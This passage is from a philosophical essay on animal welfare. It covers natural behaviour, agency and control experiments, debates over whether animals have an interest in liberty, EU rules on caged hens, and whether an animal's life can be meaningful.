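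If Kitcher is right, biology can't tell us what is good for an animal unless we first make some judgements about value. A perfectionist could accept this and use an animal's nature only to suggest what might be good for it. Perfectionism would then be an ordinary objective-list theory, and the perfectionist would have to defend each item on the list separately.

### Two conceptions of welfare

Zoo staff often try to get animals to behave as they would in the wild, and scientists have objected for decades that this doesn't always help the animals. Browning (2019), in *The Natural Behavior Debate*, thinks the disagreement has lasted so long because the two sides mean different things by welfare. On the *teleological* conception, welfare is flourishing as a member of one's kind, so natural behaviour is part of welfare. On the *subjective* conception, welfare is how life feels to the animal,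 and natural behaviour is one possible cause of it.

Examples seldom settle the argument. Zoos have given orangutans computer games, and the orangutans seem to benefit from the mental stimulation. Someone with the subjective conception would say this shows that unnatural behaviour can be good for an animal. Someone with the teleological conception could agree that the games are fun and still think the orangutans would be better off searching a forest for fruit.

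Browning then argues against the teleological conception. Natural functioning isn't sufficient for welfare, because a starving or diseased animal may be living entirely naturally, and a plant can flourish without welfare. It isn't necessary either, since painkillers and veterinary treatment are unnatural but improve animals' lives. Tigers live mostly alone in the wild, so zoos usually house them alone, yet captive tigers appear to do better in pairs. Browning concludes that if living naturally doesn't make an animal feel or function better, it is unclear how else it could benefit the animal.

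The first part of this argument works only against people who think nature is all that matters. Most defenders of natural living also value health and good feelings, and they can say that only conscious creatures have welfare. They can also accept painkillers, because relief from severe pain may matter more than the naturalness the animal loses. So Browning's case depends on the final point, that naturalness adds nothing by itself. A perfectionist will reply that it adds what the torpid tiger lacks. Browning thinks anyone who sees a loss in that tiger's life beyond the pleasures it misses should have to justify that view. That is fair, but hedonists should likewise have to justify their claim that only feelings could matter.

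Browning also suggests that the teleological conception may appeal to people because they have a romantic picture of the wild, or because they confuse welfare with biological fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. In the wild, welfare and fitness tend to go together, because the unpleasantness of hunger makes an animal look for the food it needs. In captivity they can diverge. A zoo animal with a full bowl may still feel a strong urge to search for food, although its survival no longer depends on it.

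Hedonists can therefore explain why natural behaviour usually matters. Scientists who interpreted the term for Dutch animal welfare policy define natural behaviour as what animals tend to do under natural conditions because it is pleasurable and promotes biological functioning. On this account, knowing what animals do in the wild helps keepers guess what they will enjoy or miss. Browning describes how Marian Stamp Dawkins found that red junglefowl, the wild relatives of domestic chickens, spent a lot of time foraging even when people fed them regularly. This suggested that foraging might be important to domestic chickens too, which researchers could then test.

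Dawkins, in *Using behaviour to assess animal welfare*, judges natural behaviour by the same two standards as welfare in general, the animal's health and what it wants. On this view, a keeper has no reason to encourage a behaviour that serves neither. But someone using these standards may miss some benefits. For example, mink that have had the chance to play in water later play more in their cages, which someone measuring only how much they wanted the water might overlook. The biologist Marek Špinka uses such delayed effects to argue that allowing natural behaviour is often the safest policy when we know little about an animal.

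### Musschenga on naturalness

Musschenga agrees with hedonists that something affects a conscious animal's welfare only if it affects the animal's experience. Opportunities to use natural capacities do affect experience, so they count towards welfare. But he thinks the surroundings that provide them don't have to be natural. If a chimpanzee finds computer games as absorbing as searching for food, it can flourish with the games. Someone who still wants it to have a forest must have a reason other than its welfare.

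Musschenga applies this to a Dutch plan for a "Deltapark", where farmers would keep pigs in apartment buildings next to other food industries. The pigs would have more room than on existing intensive farms and wouldn't have to make the long, stressful journey to a slaughterhouse. Even if they fared well there, many people would find the buildings unnatural, and he thinks this objection may be legitimate though it isn't about the pigs' welfare. Similarly, some Dutch farmers refused to put large yellow tags in their cows' ears. The tags seldom did much harm, but they conflicted with the relationship the farmers wanted with their animals.

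Musschenga explains these objections by saying that an animal's natural behaviour and appearance can have intrinsic value, as a Vermeer does. This value gives people moral reasons if caring about it is part of a good human life. The resulting duties concern animals, but people don't owe them *to* the animals. So Musschenga can criticise a shed full of blissful chickens without claiming that the chickens are missing anything. People who think the shed is bad for the chickens themselves may find this unsatisfying, since it makes the wrong depend on what is good for humans.

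### Flight from predators and dustbathing

When a fox chases a hare, the hare uses its speed, hearing and agility to the full. Perfectionism therefore seems to imply that the chase is good for the hare, while hedonism implies that it is bad, because the hare is terrified. A perfectionist who also values feelings can say that the running is good for the hare but the terror does it much more harm. If we give the running a made-up value of +2 and the terror −20, the chase is worth −18 to the hare. Someone can therefore value natural activity without wanting zoos to let foxes chase their hares.

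The capabilities approach gives a simpler answer, since a hare can have the opportunity to run even if no predator chases it. Nussbaum treats hunting similarly, citing a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope, which let the tiger use its strength without killing another animal. Hedonists could also recommend the ball, because the tiger enjoys it. They would disagree with Nussbaum only if the tiger would be equally happy without the ball.

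A hen dustbathes by squatting in loose earth, raking it towards her with her beak and tossing it through her feathers. She then lies on her side, rubs herself against the ground, and stands and shakes out the dust, which removes stale oil from her feathers. Hens with suitable litter dustbathe about every second day, for around half an hour. Hens on bare wire often go through the same movements without dust, which researchers call sham dustbathing. An inspector with a checklist of natural behaviours could record that these hens dustbathe, even though they have no dust to remove the oil.

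Experiments suggest that sham dustbathing is a poor substitute for bathing in litter. Hens that regain litter after a period without it tend to start bathing quickly and bathe for longer than usual, so the movements on wire don't seem to have satisfied the urge. However, hens sometimes sham dustbathe on wire even when litter is nearby, so the movements alone don't prove that a hen is frustrated.

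It is harder to tell how much hens mind going without a dustbath. When researchers made hens push open a weighted door to reach litter, the hens varied a good deal in how hard they would push. Perhaps hens enjoy dustbathing but don't suffer much without it. A hedonist would still count the missing pleasure as a loss, though a smaller one than constant frustration. As with Dawkins's hens in the enriched area, a hen's choice of litter doesn't show how well she is doing overall.

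In practice, hedonists, desire theorists and perfectionists all have a reason to give hens litter. Their views could differ about a hypothetical hen that finds bathing on wire just as satisfying as bathing in dust, and whose keeper cleans her feathers. A hedonist would say that she has lost nothing. A perfectionist would have to decide which capacity matters. If it is the capacity to make certain movements, she uses it fully, but if it is the capacity to clean her feathers with dust, she fails every time, much as a person in the experience machine fails to do what they seem to be doing. The perfectionist couldn't settle which description to use by observing hens in more detail.

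### Hardship, domestication and individual differences

A common objection to valuing natural lives is that wild animals suffer so much injury, illness, starvation and cold. Browning adds that they aren't free to behave naturally, since injury limits what they can do and stronger animals keep weaker ones away from food and mates.

Perfectionists can answer much of this because they value natural capacities, not everything that happens in nature. A parasite that weakens a hare stops it running well, so perfectionists count the parasite as bad for the hare. They can also count early death as bad because it stops an animal from developing. In many species most of the young die before they can use their adult capacities, so a perfectionist may conclude that most of these lives go badly.

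But this answer doesn't cover hardships that animals cause by using their own capacities. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, which is typical behaviour for a lion. A perfectionist can say that this is bad for the cubs but must also say whether it is good for the lion. If killing cubs doesn't count as part of his flourishing, something other than nature has to explain why, which brings back Kitcher's problem. Nussbaum can accept this more easily than a strict perfectionist, because she openly makes value judgements about which capabilities matter.

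Domestication makes it harder to say what an animal's nature is. A junglefowl hen lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year, while a modern laying hen lays about 300. If we judge by the junglefowl, every modern hen is abnormal. If we judge by the modern breed, laying 300 eggs is part of the hen's nature, and breeders can change what is good for hens by changing hens. By the same reasoning, a tiger bred to be torpid would be living according to its nature when it was torpid.

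One reply is that domestication has changed animals less than it may appear. Musschenga notes that many of the motives that suited animals to the wild may survive in their domesticated relatives, even where they no longer serve a purpose. Yeates (2018), in *Naturalness and animal welfare*, proposes measuring how natural an animal is by how closely it resembles the nearest wild population unaffected by humans, which counts as natural by definition. Scientists could use this to measure how natural a hen's behaviour is, but not whether more natural behaviour would be better for her. To find that out, they would have to study the hen, and a hedonist would say they should study her feelings.

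Species norms can also mislead people about individuals. Dogs differ in whether they prefer exercise or food. The zoologist Trevor Poole, whose work Musschenga discusses, observed that chimpanzees who enjoy computers didn't grow up in forests, and that those who did are unlikely to be interested in computers. Rollin allows for such variation by saying that individuals may emphasise different parts of the same telos. The capabilities approach can allow for it too, because under that approach each animal should have a range of opportunities but needn't take them all. John Webster, who helped write the Five Freedoms, a well-known set of welfare standards, now prefers "freedom of choice" to a standard based on normal behaviour.

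Perfectionists have more trouble with an animal that lacks a capacity altogether, like Browning's three-limbed lemur. Their view that the lemur is worse off isn't absurd, since most people would have prevented the injury if they could. But a hedonist would have prevented it too, because of the pain and the risk that the animal would cope badly.

### Natural behaviour in law

The Five Freedoms include the freedom "to express normal behaviour", which Browning points out people read in two ways. Some take "normal" to mean natural for the species. Others take it to mean whatever such animals usually do in the conditions they live in, a standard that requires much less of a farmer.

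Like the capabilities approach, Britain's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* protects an animal's opportunity to behave normally. Under section 9, people commit an offence if they don't take reasonable steps to meet the needs of an animal in their care, as far as good practice requires. Those needs include "its need to be able to exhibit normal behaviour patterns". Courts may consider any lawful purpose for which the animal is kept. The Act doesn't specify whether the opportunity matters for its own sake.

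Sweden's *Animal Welfare Act (2018:1192)* (2018) defines natural behaviour more specifically, as behaviour that animals are strongly motivated to perform and that is important for their well-being. Despite the word "natural", this comes close to Browning's position. A zoo wouldn't have to arrange for its hares to flee from foxes, because being chased doesn't improve their well-being. If a hen had no urge to dustbathe, this part of the law wouldn't require her keeper to provide dust.

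European Union rules for laying hens turn the idea into specific requirements. The 1999 directive (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1999) defines litter as loose material that enables hens to satisfy their "ethological needs", meaning their needs to behave in certain ways. The EU has prohibited bare cages since 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones. EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1999/74* says farmers must provide at least 750 square centimetres per hen (slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper), a nest, 15 centimetres of perch, and litter that allows pecking and scratching in these cages, but it doesn't mention dustbathing in its list of requirements.

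Some countries have gone further. By June 2021, Austria and Luxembourg had banned enriched cages, and Germany, Czechia and Slovakia had set dates for bans between 2025 and 2030 (European Commission, 2021). In response to the End the Cage Age petition, which had about 1.4 million signatures, the Commission promised to propose an EU-wide ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. On 25 November 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to set a new timeline (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The ruling doesn't ban cages or oblige the Commission to propose a ban by any particular date.

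The European Commission announced new plans in July 2026. Its *End the Cage Age* page gives the end of 2026 as the target for a proposal on laying hens and chickens raised for meat, and the second quarter of 2027 for one on pigs. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft of the first proposal, which the Commission is due to present on 9 December. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would have 12 years to convert, so some could keep cages until 2040. The draft may still change. In 2025, about 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages. The current standards for cage-free barns, published on EUR-Lex, require at least 250 square centimetres of littered floor per hen, with litter covering at least a third of the ground.

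## Is confinement bad for an animal that does not mind it?

The case against cages is strongest when the hens inside them are frustrated. It is harder to say what is wrong with the life of a comfortable captive animal that doesn't seem to want to leave. If it lacks anything, it is probably agency, the capacity to pursue goals and act on its surroundings by choice. A perfectionist can count agency as part of an animal's telos. People who care little about what is natural also value agency, but they disagree about whether it is good in itself or only for its effects.

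### Agency and competence

In *Environmental challenge and animal agency*, Špinka and Wemelsfelder (2011) use "agency" to mean an animal's tendency to engage with its surroundings beyond what it needs at the moment, and so to gain knowledge and skills for later. For example, a young rat that has eaten and is in no danger may still explore a drain. If a dog chases it a week later, it knows where the drain leads.

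Špinka (2019), in *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, distinguishes four levels of agency. At the first, an animal is passive or merely reacts. At the second, it pursues something it wants now, as a hungry pig does when it walks to the trough. At the third, it explores and gains skills and information for the future. At the fourth, it plans and reflects on its own past to pursue long-term goals. Exploration builds what Špinka calls competence, the tools and strategies an animal has for dealing with new and continuing challenges. A pig in a bare pen with a full trough can get the food it wants but has little chance to become more competent.

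In the wild, agency helps an animal find food and avoid harm. A keeper who provides food and keeps out predators removes much of this need for agency. Agency could still matter because the animal enjoys exploring and solving problems, in which case a hedonist will want it to have the chance. Or agency could be good for the animal regardless of what it feels. Wemelsfelder (2025), in *Animal agency*, a policy briefing on Scottish farms, reports that animals find developing competence rewarding in its own right. But this finding is compatible with hedonism, since an activity can be rewarding simply because it is pleasant, even if it brings no food or other prize.

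### Do animals value control?

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is free, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, notes that researchers have found this in several species over several decades, and takes it as evidence that animals value effort and learning. But individual results can be mixed. In 2010 Ragen McGowan and colleagues offered six captive grizzly bears loose apples, apples inside a box, and an empty box. Five of the six ate apples from the box, and all of them spent longer handling it than the empty one, but they ate more of the loose apples. In 2021 Mikel Delgado and colleagues gave 17 pet cats a choice between food on a tray and food in a puzzle feeder, and the cats ate more from the tray.

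The bears evidently didn't treat work only as something to avoid. But they may have opened the box to learn whether it was a dependable source of food, which would be useful if the loose apples ran out. Or they may have enjoyed opening it. Neither explanation requires working for food to be good for a bear in itself.

Other experiments separate the effects of control from the effects of the rewards or shocks an animal controls. Researchers pair two animals and let only one operate a device, but both get the same rewards or shocks at the same times. Any consistent difference between the groups should therefore come from control. *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (Schmidt, 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. They gave dogs electric shocks that some could stop by pressing a panel, while the others had to wait for the shocks to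 end. The dogs with control recovered quickly. Six of the eight dogs without control later failed almost every time to escape shocks that they could have escaped. Psychologists call this learned helplessness.

In a 1986 experiment that used rewards instead of shocks, Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux raised infant rhesus monkeys in small groups. Some monkeys could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats, while others received the same things whatever they did. In later tests, the monkeys with control got used to a frightening toy more quickly and explored an unfamiliar playroom more.

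In a 2004 study of 12 heifers, Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom looked for an immediate reaction to success. Six heifers learned to press a panel that opened a gate, with food 15 metres beyond it. Each of the other six was paired with a learner and waited at a gate that opened after the same delay as her partner's. When the learners had clearly improved, they were more likely to have a high heart rate and tended to move more vigorously towards the food than their partners did. Hagen and Broom considered the evidence inconclusive. The sample was small, and moving vigorously can itself raise the heart rate.

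These experiments suggest that control can affect how animals feel and cope, even when it doesn't change what they receive. That gives a hedonist a reason to provide it. But the experiments can't show that control is good for an animal apart from its effects, because an animal that valued control for itself could behave exactly like one that merely enjoyed it.

Wemelsfelder reports that dairy cows don't clearly prefer being indoors or outdoors, but do prefer having the choice. They may like choosing, but a choice would also help a cow that cared only about comfort, because the more comfortable place changes from day to day. Suppose a cow's day averages +5 in the place that suits her that day and +1 in the other, and the farmer guesses correctly on 70% of days. If the farmer decides, she averages 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. If she decides, and always chooses well, she averages 5. Having the choice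 then raises her average by 1.2, even if she takes no pleasure in choosing.

Researchers can also use weighted doors, like those in the experiments on hens and litter, to find out what captive animals miss. In 2001 Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let 16 farmed mink push through such doors to reach compartments containing things such as toys or a pool. The mink pushed the heaviest weights to reach the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the mink produced more of the stress hormone cortisol, much as they did after a day without food. So animals from generations of caged stock can strongly want something their cages lack. However, these mink had already used the pool, and mink that have never swum may not miss swimming as much.

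Franks points out that such tests are likely to underestimate how much animals value choice itself. To take part, an animal has to learn how the doors work and decide which to push. A mink in a bare cage makes few decisions of any kind, and the experiment can't measure how hard it would work to change that, because taking part already gives it decisions to make. Franks suggests using tests that require fewer decisions. In one, researchers let an animal associate a place with an experience, then see how long it stays there when the experience is no longer available.

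### Boredom and repetitive behaviour

An animal may also mind its confinement without wanting anything in particular. Špinka and Wemelsfelder suggest that monotonous, predictable surroundings may lead to apathy and boredom. Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason tested this idea in a 2012 study of mink, some living in small, bare cages and others in large cages with water and things to climb and chew. They presented the mink with objects ranging from treats to the kind of glove that handlers use to catch them. They reasoned that an apathetic animal would take little interest in any of these, a depressed one would lose interest in pleasant things, and a bored one would welcome almost anything. The mink from bare cages approached the objects sooner and investigated them for longer, even those that mink usually avoid.

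This fits boredom better than apathy or depression. But it doesn't prove that the mink felt bad between tests, since they may have found the objects more interesting because they had seen so few.

Some captive animals pace, sway or bite the bars for hours. In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared captive carnivores and found that species that range widely in the wild, such as polar bears, tend to pace more. Keepers can sometimes reduce such behaviour by giving the animals more to do. Jason Wagman and colleagues reported in 2018 that bears of four species explored more and engaged in repetitive behaviour less when they had to work for food.

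The time an animal spends pacing can be a misleading measure of its misery, as Georgia Mason and Naomi Latham explain in a 2004 review. Conditions that cause repetitive behaviour usually worsen welfare by other measures too. But among animals in the same poor conditions, those that perform the most repetitive behaviour often seem to fare better than those that perform little. The movements may soothe them, or may be a habit left over from an earlier cage. So if one bear paces and another lies still, a keeper can't assume the still one minds its enclosure less.

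### When an animal seems not to mind

A keeper who says that an animal doesn't mind captivity may mean that it looks calm, or that it stays inside when someone opens the door. Franks gives several reasons to doubt that either observation is enough to show how good the animal's life is.

Housing can change what an animal wants, so its wants may not show what is good for it. In experiments in the 1960s, rats worked hard to get opioid drugs. In a later study, rats that lived with companions in more complex surroundings avoided the drug, though other researchers have had mixed success in repeating that result. Poor welfare can also weaken wants. Pigs and horses usually like sugar water, but some in poor condition make no effort to get it. An animal that ignores an open door may therefore be content, afraid or too dispirited to explore.

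Animals can also choose only from the options people give them. Franks notes that researchers working within existing farming systems would not ask whether an animal wants to leave captivity altogether. A sow may prefer straw to bare concrete, but researchers cannot tell from that choice whether she would prefer woodland to both.

Breeding also changes what animals want, in real cases as well as imaginary ones like Browning's torpid tigers. For thousands of years people have bred from the animals least inclined to flee or escape. A sheep may stand quietly in its field partly because farmers slaughtered the sheep that kept jumping the fence. It may have no hidden desire for freedom and really not mind being confined, because people preferred animals like that. For a hedonist, its contentment is good for it whatever the cause, but it might still be happier elsewhere.

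Others think the origin of contentment matters in itself. *Towards an interspecies health policy* (Nieuwland, 2020) discusses the philosopher Wayne Sumner's view that a person's satisfaction counts fully towards welfare only if it is authentic. Contentment that rests on deception or manipulation isn't authentic. Sumner applies this requirement only to beings that can judge their own lives, so he assesses most animals' welfare by whether their experience is agreeable. The philosopher Richard Haynes thinks this standard is too low. An animal may seem satisfied because of conditioning, or because it doesn't know what else is possible, so Haynes wants people to assess its welfare only after giving it enough opportunities.

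Nieuwland adds that animals can endorse a way of life by choosing it, even if they can't reflect on it. He borrows a distinction from the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka. Micro-agency is making daily choices within a way of life that someone else has set, as when a dog decides which end of the garden to lie in. Macro-agency is exploring different ways of life, such as living mainly with people or mainly with other dogs. On Nieuwland's account, a dog that has tried both and returns to its owner gives better evidence of a good life than a dog that has never left the house.

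This test can create wants as well as reveal them, because a mink that tries a pool may afterwards miss something it never missed before. Franks suspects that there may be no single "normal" strength of motivation for anything. If so, researchers can't find out what an animal wanted before its surroundings influenced it, but they can still compare how it fares in different surroundings.

### The interest in liberty

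Suppose an animal has had many such opportunities and really is content in captivity. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that confinement in itself does not harm animals of most species. For Cochrane, an individual has an interest in whatever affects how well its life goes. He accepts that animals often have a strong interest in liberty as a means of avoiding suffering, but denies that most have an interest in liberty for its own sake.

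Cochrane thinks most people do have such an interest. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life but doesn't know that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Most of us think he would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. Cochrane explains this by arguing that people are autonomous, meaning that they can form, revise and pursue their own conception of a good life. The programme prevents Truman from doing this. Most animals have desires and act on them but can't reflect on whether to have them, so an owner who controls a horse's life doesn't deprive it of autonomy.

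The philosopher Tom Regan has proposed a less demanding kind of autonomy, which requires only that an animal has preferences and can act to satisfy them. Cochrane agrees that many animals are autonomous in this sense. But he argues that a well-treated dog can still exercise this autonomy by seeking food, comfort and company, even though its owner decides where it lives and when it goes out. A well-treated human slave, by contrast, can't form and follow her own life plan. As a precaution, Cochrane would ban keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, because they may be able to reflect on their desires.

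In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Valéry Giroux replies that Cochrane relies on the wrong conception of liberty. Positive liberty means governing one's own life, which may require autonomy. Negative liberty is freedom from interference, and republican liberty is freedom from anyone's power to interfere at will. Giroux argues that a being needs only agency to have an interest in negative or republican liberty, and that a right to be free should protect this interest.

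If republican liberty matters to animals, a cat whose owner always leaves the door open is still unfree, because the owner could shut it at any time. Schmidt asks why an animal should care about a power that nobody uses. A person may feel humiliated by depending on another's goodwill, but a cat presumably doesn't. Negative liberty is easier to apply to animals, because a shut door changes what a cat can do.

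Schmidt argues that even if liberty is good for animals only as a means to other things, people can't simply provide those things and leave out the liberty. Keepers often don't know what those things are. They can't ask a horse what it would enjoy, horses differ, and what an animal wants changes as it grows up. Having more options makes each animal more likely to find what suits it. Lack of control can also do lasting damage, as it did to Seligman and Maier's dogs. And while a person can understand why a doctor has to hold them still, an animal may experience only the restraint.

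As a student in Santiago, Schmidt knew a dog called Tommy. One family fed him, but he came and went as he pleased, barking at cars, visiting the neighbours and sometimes escorting Schmidt home. Schmidt thinks this freedom gave Tommy a better chance of a good life than most pet dogs have. One happy dog is weak evidence, but Schmidt claims only a presumption in favour of freedom, which other considerations, such as preventing suffering, can outweigh.

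A hedonist can accept all of this. Schmidt's argument about ignorance also weakens as people learn more about what animals enjoy. In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) imagines a ranger who knows everything relevant and plans every minute of a horse's life so that her desires for food, exercise and company are always satisfied. The horse, Florence, never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks she would be better off if she could, even if she were no more satisfied, because liberty is the opportunity to determine the course of one's life. On this view, liberty belongs on an objective list of things that are good for animals.

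Our unease about Florence may have another explanation. Wilcox notes that if Florence were free, she would form more specific desires, perhaps to swim in a particular lake or to avoid a particular horse. We may be imagining the satisfaction she would get from fulfilling them. It is also hard to imagine a horse that enjoys being led to every meal as much as finding its own. If we can't help picturing Florence's confined life as duller, our reaction doesn't show that liberty is good for her apart from her feelings and desires.

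Wilcox's main argument compares animals with people who lack autonomy. James, a severely autistic man in residential care, usually gets more satisfaction from playing Jenga than from sitting alone, but sometimes insists on sitting alone. He also has a strong desire to do as he is told, so his support worker could satisfy more of his desires by ordering him to play. Wilcox thinks this would be wrong because James should be able to make his own choices, even if he can't form a plan for his life. If agency is enough to make liberty good for James, it should be enough for a horse.

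Cochrane accepts that his view also denies some humans an intrinsic interest in liberty, and points out that nobody thinks putting a baby in a nappy harms it. That reply is less convincing about James, who has a definite preference about how to spend his afternoon. But even if the support worker acts wrongly by failing to respect him, she may not reduce his welfare. Wilcox needs the further claim that disrespecting an agent's choices harms the agent, which a hedonist will reject.

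Wilcox thinks people may override an animal's choice when it would have a devastating effect on the animal, because animals can't understand some of the risks they take. Wilcox and Cochrane disagree about cases in which the risk is small or absent. Cochrane sees nothing to regret when an owner overrides a harmless whim, while Wilcox thinks the animal loses something, though perhaps not much.

### A bear in a zoo

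A brown bear might spend its whole life in a good zoo. It is healthy, doesn't pace and seldom uses the door that its keepers leave open to a second enclosure. A hedonist would say the bear's life is good if it feels good to the bear, but would still want to know whether the bear could enjoy more. The keepers could hide its food in boxes, as McGowan did, and see how it responds. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal welfare, agency, and animal–computer interaction*, suggest that computers can also give captive animals more choice and mental challenge. Wemelsfelder warns that animals may overuse computer games in a way that resembles addiction, so the keepers would need to check that the bear wasn't playing compulsively.

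A desire theorist would ask what the bear wants. Cochrane would let the zoo keep the bear as long as it didn't suffer, though he would not say the same about a chimpanzee. Schmidt would want the bear to have a wide range of options, even if it now used few of them. Wilcox would agree and add that the bear benefits from choosing between them. For Nieuwland, the open door provides only micro-agency, because the bear can choose between two enclosures but not between living in a zoo and in a forest.

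If animals have a right to be free, as Giroux argues, the bear's comfort doesn't justify keeping it. But releasing it might soon kill it. Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* argues that animals that understand their surroundings and can make appropriate decisions have an interest in freedom, even when freedom brings a risk of hunger, disease or predators. This fits a wild bear better than one that has never had to find its own food, so it is a stronger argument against capturing bears than for releasing them. A critic of zoos could add that the bear lacks these abilities because the zoo never let it develop them. That is a reason not to breed more bears for captivity, but it doesn't make release any safer for this one.

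### A cat kept indoors

Letting a pet cat outside is usually a realistic option. In *A Defense of Free-Roaming Cats from a Hedonist Account of Feline Well-being* (2020), the philosopher Cheryl Abbate argues that hedonism supports doing so, although many people assume a hedonist would keep the cat in, where it is safe from traffic, fights and disease. In her view, animals take particular pleasure in behaviour that is normal for their species. For cats this includes patrolling a territory, which requires going outdoors. Abbate concludes that owners have a duty to give their cats outdoor access, and that the risks don't justify keeping all cats inside permanently.

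Whether a hedonist should agree about a particular cat depends on how much it enjoys the outdoors and how dangerous the outdoors is. Suppose a cat would live for 15 years indoors at an average of +3 a year, for a total of 45. If it would average +5 a year with access to the outdoors, counting any injuries and a possibly painful death, it would reach the same total in nine years. On these invented figures, an owner in a quiet village should let the cat out if it is likely to live for more than nine years, but an owner beside a busy road, where it might live for only four, should keep it indoors.

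Cochrane could make the same calculation, since he thinks a cat's interest in roaming depends on what roaming does for it. Wilcox would give some extra weight to letting the cat decide, so the door should sometimes be open even if the cat would be slightly happier with it shut. But a cat can't understand the danger of traffic, so Wilcox could accept a shut door beside the busy road. Protecting the birds and other small animals that cats kill may also be a good reason to keep a cat indoors, but the cat may still be worse off for it.

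Owners can choose something between total confinement and total freedom. A fenced garden gives a cat some territory and keeps it away from traffic. Cities sometimes do something similar for dogs. In an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), Dayton Martindale, a doctoral student who writes about animal agency, praises Boulder's off-leash parks and its Voice and Sight programme as ways for public institutions to support that agency.

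Some cats seem happy to stay indoors. Schmidt accepts that a particular cat may prefer this, but says it doesn't justify confining every cat. A cat that has never been outside may ignore the garden because it is content indoors, or because the outdoors is unfamiliar. Its owner could test this by letting it out for a few weeks. The cat might still choose to stay indoors, or it might cry at the door every evening afterwards.

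## Can an animal's life be meaningful?

A cat that happily stays indoors might spend fifteen years eating, sleeping and watching the street. Even people who agree that the cat fares well and chose this life may feel that the life doesn't amount to much. Philosophers who write about meaning in life discuss a similar worry about people. Until recently, most of them assumed that animals' lives couldn't be meaningful.

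### The Blob and Martin Luther King

In *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals*, Purves and Delon (2017) borrow the philosopher Susan Wolf's character the Blob, who watches television, eats junk food and does almost nothing else. They contrast him with Martin Luther King, who led a successful campaign for civil rights in the United States. Most people would call King's life meaningful and the Blob's meaningless, but it is harder to say what the Blob's life lacks. Perhaps he has no projects he could care about, or his projects are trivial, or he does nothing for anyone else.

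Purves and Delon distinguish meaning from welfare by imagining two versions of King who achieve exactly the same things. One is content, while the other is anxious and insecure and bears petty grudges. The anxious King fares worse, but his life seems no less meaningful.

A life doesn't become meaningful just by feeling meaningful, either. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, discusses the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only for it to roll down each time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods injected Sisyphus with a substance that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought at first that this would make Sisyphus's life meaningful, but most philosophers now disagree. Thomas points out that people who worry that their lives are meaningless wouldn't think a pill had solved the problem if it only made their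 lives feel meaningful. If that is right, the drugged chicken's bliss can't make its life meaningful.

### Theories that exclude animals

Wolf's own theory combines two common pieces of advice, to find your passion and to be part of something larger than yourself. In her words, meaning "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something worth loving and act on that love, such as by creating, protecting or promoting its object. Wolf calls this fitting fulfilment. A woman who centres her life on her pet goldfish may be fulfilled, but Wolf doubts that a goldfish merits so much devotion. A doctor who does valuable work but finds it tedious isn't fulfilled.

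Purves and Delon explain that fulfilment, for Wolf, includes seeing its object as good or worthwhile independently of oneself. A dog may adore her puppies without being able to judge that they are worth adoring, so her devotion may not count as fulfilment in this sense. If fulfilment were only a pleasant feeling, any animal that can feel pleasure could probably have it.

Purves and Delon think that meaning doesn't require fulfilment, because people call King's life meaningful without finding out how he felt about it. Thomas adds the example of Vincent van Gogh, who suffered from serious depression for most of his life. But Wolf accepts that fulfilling projects can bring stress and pain, and King and van Gogh presumably cared a great deal about their work. So these examples show that meaning doesn't require happiness, but it may still require caring about something, and the dog clearly cares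 about her puppies.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argued in a 2013 book that people give their lives meaning by directing their reason towards the fundamental conditions of human life, through morality, enquiry and art. In his view, health, pleasure and the use of the senses don't count, because people share them with other animals. Purves and Delon object that this account also excludes young children and some people with cognitive disabilities. It would also exclude highly intelligent aliens who took no interest in human life. Metz could include the aliens by replacing "human" with "rational", but that would still leave out animals. The children are a harder problem for him, although some people would accept that a baby's life isn't meaningful yet.

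Hauskeller's *Living like a Dog* describes a third theory, Antti Kauppinen's, in which happiness is the good of a passive subject of experience and meaning is the good of an active agent. Animals are agents in some respects, so their lives could have meaning by this definition. But Kauppinen thinks an ideally meaningful life also forms a coherent whole, in which challenging efforts lead to lasting success and earlier efforts help later ones. For example, a scientist's failures at thirty might teach her how to make a discovery at sixty. A hare's life lacks this structure even if it outruns one fox on Monday and another on Thursday, and the hare can't look back over its life or plan the rest of it.

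Purves and Delon reply that impulsive people can lead meaningful lives, and that having a child or getting divorced can change a life's direction without making it meaningless. They add that an animal's life could have meaningful chapters even if these don't form a story. Kauppinen is describing an ideal, so he could agree that a life can fall short of it and still have some meaning. Hauskeller asks why a life should have to go anywhere, given that people and animals both live only in the present.

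Taylor later changed his mind about Sisyphus. By 1987 he thought that meaning required creating something new, which even a happy Sisyphus never does. He thought animals don't either, because every sparrow does what sparrows have always done. Hauskeller replies that sparrows differ more than casual observers notice, and that a new nocturne by Chopin is still another nocturne. His reply shows that there is no sharp line between new and old, but it doesn't show that a sparrow creates as much as Chopin did.

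### Purves and Delon's conditions

The philosophers Aaron Smuts and Ben Bramble set a much lower standard for a meaningful life. They hold, roughly, that a life is meaningful if it makes the world better in some way. On this view, a dog that saves a drowning child has a meaningful life even if it doesn't understand what it did.

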